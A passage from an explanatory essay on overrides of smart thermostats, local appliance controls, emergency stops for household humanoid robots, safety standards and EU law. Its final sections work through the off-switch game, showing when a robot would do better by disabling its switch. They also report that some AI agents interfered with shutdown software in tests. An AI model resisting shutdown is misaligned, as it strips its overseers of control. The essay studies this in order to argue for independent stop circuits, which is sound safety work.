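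Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, broadly supports the appliance rules and wants people to know when and why their heating behaves differently. BEAMA (2026), a manufacturers' association, wrote that, based on its members' feedback, the regulations "cannot be implemented in their current form". It asked for changes to limit the cost to consumers.

### Blackouts, heat and cold

The argument for limiting overrides is that electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment, and if demand gets too high, the grid operator may have to cut off whole districts. A locked thermostat reduces cooling only for people who joined a programme, whereas a blackout shuts off all cooling, lights, lifts and medical equipment, including for people who never joined. During a winter storm in February 2021, shortages in Texas left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power. The state's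 health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold.

People are also most likely to override on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the grid most needs them to use less power. A programme that has worked well on warm days may therefore cut demand by much less on the hottest one. This will be a bigger problem as grids depend more on households. The British government, for example, wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030.

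Studies of demand response suggest that programmes can save a lot of electricity without locking owners out of their thermostats. Newsham and Bowker reviewed North American trials in 2010 and concluded that high prices on a few critical days, combined with equipment that cuts consumption automatically, could reduce a home's peak demand by at least 30%. They found little evidence of substantial hardship, particularly where people had an override. Ordinary time-of-use prices reduced peak demand by only about 5%. This indicates that automation accounts for most of the reduction, since few people adjust a thermostat when the saving is small, either to use less electricity or to reverse an automatic cut.

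Overrides can also cancel the savings. In two field experiments published in 2022, Brandon and colleagues found that smart thermostats had no measurable effect on households' energy use, largely because people overrode the efficient settings. But those thermostats were meant to save energy every day, and people may tolerate a warm room more readily for three hours than for a whole summer.

Health risks should limit what a company can impose. The World Health Organization recommends keeping homes at 18°C or more in cold weather. In the heatwave of June 2021, heat killed 619 people in the Canadian province of British Columbia, and the province's coroners found that 98% of them had died indoors. Most were elderly, and many lived alone. Few had air conditioning, so their deaths are not direct evidence about thermostat programmes, but they show how dangerous a hot home can be. An afternoon at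 26°C poses no danger to a healthy adult, but the 31°C that some of Xcel's members reported might endanger someone with heart disease, and a company that has locked 22,000 thermostats doesn't know which homes those people live in.

The thermostat measures the room's temperature, so a lock could release at a set point, say 28°C. A programme could also exempt people with medical conditions, limit a lock to two or three hours, or charge members for overriding instead of forbidding it. A charge would still let someone who feels faint turn on the cooling, but most members who are only warm would probably wait. These measures would lose some of the extra megawatts saved by locking, but members would have less reason to leave the programme after a lockout.

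A public appeal leaves customers in control of their thermostats. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked all its Colorado customers to set theirs to 78°F or higher from 3 until 10 p.m. Three years earlier, it had locked Talarico's thermostat at about that temperature. An appeal reaches far more homes than AC Rewards does, but Xcel can't know in advance how many will comply.

On balance, a lock is justified only when the alternative is cutting people off altogether and members have separately and knowingly agreed to it. For routine events, the company can recruit enough members to make up for those who override.

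### Minimum local control for heating, a cooker and a lock

Local control means someone standing next to the appliance can use its essential functions without a phone, an account or an internet connection. Which functions are essential depends on what happens when the appliance gets stuck.

Heating can do harm whether it's on or off. The owner needs a control on the wall or on the appliance that turns the heat up, down and off. If the network fails, the system should keep to its last schedule, and a separate cut-out should stop it from overheating. With a simple electric heater, a mechanical thermostat can do most of this without software, and a basic one sells for around £20. A heat pump is harder because a computer has to manage the compressor. Its local control will be a software switch, but the software can run inside the appliance.

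For a cooker, "off" matters most. Cutting the power is almost always safe because the pan cools down, so a cooker suits a category 0 stop better than most machines do. Many British kitchens already have a wall switch that cuts power to an electric cooker, but if it is behind the hob, a person would have to reach over a fire to use it. The controls on the cooker itself have been getting worse. In *The disappearing off switch*, the technology columnist Magid (2025) describes struggling to turn off an induction hob whose flat touch panel "may or may not respond". One physical off button for the whole hob would fix that, though the maker would have to add a switch and seal its hole in the glass against spills. Remote start is a convenience that nobody needs in an outage, so the maker can leave it out of the local controls.

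People inside a house must be able to open a door lock by hand in the dark, without power, as with the mechanical releases that China now requires in cars. From the outside, the door should stay locked when the power fails but still let the owner in. Some smart locks are motors that fit over an existing lock, so the old key still works and the backup costs nothing extra. Others have no keyhole, but have two metal contacts where the owner can hold a battery to power the keypad. The contacts are cheap, but they don't help if the electronics have failed. A keyhole still works in that case, but burglars can pick it and somebody has to keep the key outside the house.

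Eight Sleep's update gives some idea of how much work it takes a maker to add local control late. The company started sending the update within about a day to beds already in people's homes, so those beds must already have had a Bluetooth radio. The company had not chosen to write the software to use it. Maintaining local control probably takes more work than adding it, because the maker has to test every new version of the app and the appliance with the server switched off.

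## Emergency stops for household robots

Cutting the power makes a cooker safe, but it can make a robot that balances on two legs fall over. Several companies plan to sell such robots for the home. The heads of Figure and Tesla have both announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026, according to The Robot Report.

Another is NEO, made by the Californian company 1X. It is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. Customers reserved 10,000 in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), but in April 2026 the company was still giving priority to its own staff, who test the robots at home. In July, Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reported that the first deliveries to households were due later that year.

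### How an owner stops NEO

Owners can command 1X's NEO robot by voice or through a phone app that holds its chore schedule, according to the product page, *NEO*. The published specifications include hand speed and battery capacity but no emergency stop, and neither the launch announcement nor 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) mentions one. NEO may still have one, and 1X may explain it in a manual or in the terms of sale, which customers see only at purchase.

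Saying "stop" would be the natural way to stop a household robot. The command would have to pass through microphones and speech recognition, as the request about the reading lights did in the Lynk & Co. A robot that mishears something else as "stop" only pauses, so the maker can let it react to anything that sounds similar. Missing a real "stop" is more serious, and a noisy kitchen makes that more likely, so speech can't be the only control.

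Even a perfect stop button would not prevent one sudden blow. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres per second and cover the length of an arm in about a tenth of a second, before anyone can react. Soft padding and limits on force have to protect people from such blows. A stop button is useful when the robot keeps doing something wrong, such as pushing a door against a child's foot or walking towards the stairs.

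### Who else can operate the robot

NEO works by itself by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert, to guide it. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes this person as wearing a virtual reality headset and having access to the robot's cameras. The owner has several controls over these sessions:

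- The owner schedules each session in the app and can end it at any time, and the robot's ears light up blue while the operator has control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.
- The owner can define no-go zones and have people blurred in the operator's view, The Jerusalem Post reports.
- The owner can opt out of helping to improve NEO with data from its chores, according to the company's FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

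The opt-out is hard to reconcile with what 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said. The Jerusalem Post reports that buyers of the first robots will have to agree to let operators look into their homes so that the company can collect training data. Buyers also have few written assurances so far. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers visitors to its website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras, and the pre-order terms describe product information on the site as a "general illustration" that carries no warranty. The terms of sale will therefore matter more than what the company has told journalists.

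Ending a session removes the human operator, but NEO may then carry on by itself. An owner who wants it to stand still needs to give a separate command.

The owner can also pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a VR headset. A former partner could misuse this access, as with a car's app, but would also control the robot's arms and a camera inside the home. Unplugging the router may not cut off remote access, because 1X lists 5G as well as Wi-Fi among NEO's connections. Guests, children and cleaners have no account, and the blue light is their only sign that someone is watching. The light would be more trustworthy if it shared a circuit with the remote connection, as the Echo's red light does with its microphones.

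### Why a robot falls when it loses power

A person standing still constantly makes small corrections at the ankles to stay balanced, and a two-legged robot has to do the same with motors. Sensors measure how far it is leaning, a computer works out the correction, and the motors push against the floor. The robot can't make these corrections without power.

By a rough calculation, a robot of NEO's height that stayed rigid and tipped over from a five-degree lean would hit the floor a little over a second later, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). In practice its knees would probably give way and it would crumple instead. NEO's joints turn easily when pushed, which makes the robot gentler to bump into but also means they would offer little support without power. The robot weighs 30 kilograms and could land on a toddler whether it toppled or crumpled.

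1X says NEO scores below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, which combines how strongly and for how long an impact accelerates the head. US crash tests generally allow up to 700. The low score is reassuring, but 1X does not specify the kind of impact, so it may describe a blow from an arm rather than a fall.

Makers of other robots have chosen different kinds of stop. Rainbow Robotics sells a four-legged robot called RBQ. FFTAI's *After Operation Completion* is part of the manual for Fourier's GR1 humanoid, and FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches* describes Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility.

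| Control | What the robot does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| RBQ: button on the body | Its joints resist movement and ignore commands | It may sink to the ground |
| RBQ: emergency button in the app | It loses power to all motors | Its legs don't lock, so it can slide, roll or fall |
| GR1: "Stand" on the remote control | It stops moving but stays upright | It still depends on its balance software |
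| Digit: automatic response to a fault | It crouches, and lies curled up once it powers off | It needs power and balance while it crouches |

Rainbow Robotics tells users to reserve the app's button for critical situations and to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching. Fourier tells GR1 users to press the emergency stop when the robot is about to fall, perhaps because the motors can throw its limbs around while correcting its balance.

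### What a controlled stop needs

For a humanoid, a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, could work like this:

1. The robot stops walking and stops its arms, but keeps hold of whatever it is carrying.
2. It widens its stance and bends its knees.
3. It settles on its knees or on the floor, where it has no further to fall.
4. The motors lose power.

This takes a few seconds, some clear floor, and working sensors, motors and balance software. It also needs power, but not much. Three seconds at one kilowatt uses 3,000 joules, about a thousandth of what NEO's battery holds, so a small backup supply would be enough if the main one failed.

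The balance software may be what has failed, so the robot also needs a cruder way to slow its fall that works without it. One option is to connect each motor's windings together when the power goes off. As the robot falls, its weight turns the motors, which generates a current in the closed loop that resists the turning. The robot still goes down, but more slowly. Because the resistance fades as the movement slows, a person trapped underneath can still push a limb aside.

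The designer also has to decide what happens when somebody presses the button while the robot is on the stairs or carrying a pan of boiling water. As ISO wrote of factory machines, the person pressing it shouldn't have to think about the consequences. Makers should keep the robot out of situations where they can't find a safe way for it to stop.

### The standards for household and industrial robots

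ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. It covers robots that fetch and carry things at home and robots that people ride or wear. It requires the maker to assess hazards such as loss of balance and to treat stopping, speed, force and stability as safety matters. For emergency stops, it relies on the general machinery standards. A draft revision, listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024), applies to service robots more broadly.

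A newer standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and fall over without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. It also excludes robots that move entirely under an operator's control. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, so the requirements may change.

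ISO 25785-1, which is still unfinished, isn't meant for household robots. ISO began work on it because factories were already using machines that have to balance, and its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks didn't deal with them. Warehouse operators can train their staff and fence off the robot, but homes are harder to make safe because they have children, pets, loose rugs and stairs. Makers of household robots would still do well to apply the standard's stability requirements once it is finished.

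Robot makers may take time to agree on common rules for humanoids. Their representatives meet every quarter at the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, to work out these rules. FutureParty describes the talks as contentious, with some companies putting safety first and others worried that strict rules will hold back innovation.

### What EU law requires

1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027. In the EU, its robots will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a standstill and takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, power to its moving parts must be cut off. If the machine needs power to stay still, it must monitor that it remains still.

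Most machines also need an emergency stop, which must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A balancing robot's stop therefore can't just cut the power if the robot could then fall on someone. Like ISO's emergency stop standard, the regulation exempts machines on which such a stop would not reduce the risk. If a stop button would topple the robot, that is a reason to design a better stop, though a maker might use it to claim the exemption.

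More generally, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state is especially important for a humanoid robot, because it can fall if it loses power while standing.

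Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first is AI for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second is AI that is either a product with its own EU safety laws, such as a toy or lift, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to check the product. A chatbot on a phone is normally in neither group.

Cars are on a separate list of products, along with aircraft and trains. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take it into account when it writes AI rules under vehicle law. For a driver, the UN regulations on assistance and automated driving therefore matter more than the AI Act.

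Article 14 of the Act originally applied directly to machinery, including robots. Machine builders objected to complying with two sets of rules, and the July 2026 amendment appears to treat machinery more like cars, with the Commission adding AI requirements to the machinery rules. If so, Article 14 will be a model for the rules on household robots but will not itself bind their makers.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside check of machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A robot that uses AI to fold laundry but a conventional circuit to stop should avoid this check. A robot that uses AI to decide when to stop for a child may need it. Makers therefore have a reason to keep AI out of the stop function. However, 1X writes that NEO's on-board computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions". It is unclear whether a model that changes only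 through the maker's updates counts as self-evolving.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the same amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The off-switch game

A stop button is useless if the robot keeps people from pressing it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off. In the model, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

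The robot's goal in the model is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it finds a pile of papers on the kitchen floor and considers throwing them away. It estimates a 90% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10, and a 10% chance that they are tax records, in which case it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | If the papers are rubbish | If they are tax records | Average value |
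|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −2 | 7.9 |

A robot does better by deferring to someone who never errs than by acting alone, because that person stops it only when the papers matter. More generally, if U is the value of the action and switching off is worth 0, deferring yields the average of max(U, 0). Whatever values U can take, this is at least as much as the robot would get by always acting or always switching off.

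People do make mistakes, though. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whatever the papers are, deferring yields

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person makes mistakes more often than that, ignoring the switch gives a better result by the robot's own estimate.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident, and a robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring. If a robot is 99% sure an item is rubbish, acting alone yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. Deferring is therefore better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time.

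The robot's confidence also has to be justified. Suppose it is 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time, and the owner is wrong 10% of the time. The robot would estimate that acting alone is better, but it would score 7 that way, compared with 7.9 if it let the owner decide, and it would throw away more tax records.

The value also depends on the kind of mistake the owner makes. If the owner approves everything without looking, the value returns to 7, the same as with no oversight. It drops to 6.75 if the owner catches every bad action but nervously stops a quarter of the good ones.

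### Assumptions and replies

The result assumes that the robot aims at the person's good, its uncertainty is realistic, the person knows whether the action is good, and asking has no downside. If asking lowers the outcome's value by 1 in the example, because the owner has to get up and look, the threshold falls from 18% to 9%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error. The original assumed particular mathematical forms for both, which the paper criticises as typically unrealistic. In the extended model, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The main weakness remains, since a robot with bad estimates will still draw the wrong conclusion.

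*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, even a robot that helps a perfectly rational person may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, because it has seen something the person hasn't. This could plausibly happen in a home, where a robot may be holding up a shelf that the owner, in the next room, thinks it is pulling down.

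In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that if people are imperfect at giving orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that follows every order literally. This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of people. If it has overlooked something they care about, it may disobey for bad reasons. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should judge when to obey but lean towards obedience.

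Their argument is convincing for ordinary orders. A robot should refuse an owner's order to mix bleach and ammonia, which would release toxic gas. The argument is much weaker for an emergency stop. If an unnecessary stop is itself safe, the owner can restart the robot and lose only a few minutes, but a robot that overrules a necessary stop may injure someone. The person pressing the button may also have seen something the robot's cameras missed, in which case the robot's own estimate is least useful.

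### Keeping the stop circuit separate from the AI

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if programmers describe people's goals incorrectly. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right, such as one small, verified module. In tests, some AI agents have interfered with software meant to shut them down, which is another reason to make a robot's stop circuit independent of its AI.

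In a household robot, the emergency stop button could connect to a small safety controller with its own tilt sensor, a backup power supply and a short fixed program for kneeling. When someone presses the button, the controller takes control of the motors from the main computer and lowers the robot. A separate timer cuts the power after, say, four seconds, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling, and the motor windings then slow any remaining fall. The AI has no wire that could keep the motors on, so it can't prevent the shutdown, whatever it has learned.

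The safety controller has to be separate from the robot's main software on the network too. If the maker can rewrite the controller with the same update that adds a new chore, a faulty update or an intruder can disable both. A remote operator should be able to trigger the stop, but only somebody in the room should be able to reset it, because that person can check whether a child is under the robot.

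One button on the robot's back isn't enough, since a frightened person would have to walk up to a moving machine to press it. A second button could hang on a wall or on a cord around an older person's neck. It would need a radio link, which can fail, so it should work like the normally closed buttons on factory machines. The button sends a signal several times a second, and the robot kneels if the signal stops. A flat battery in the button will therefore sometimes make the robot kneel. Some people will also press the button for fun, as with a passenger's brake in a robotaxi, but stopping a robot at home doesn't block traffic.
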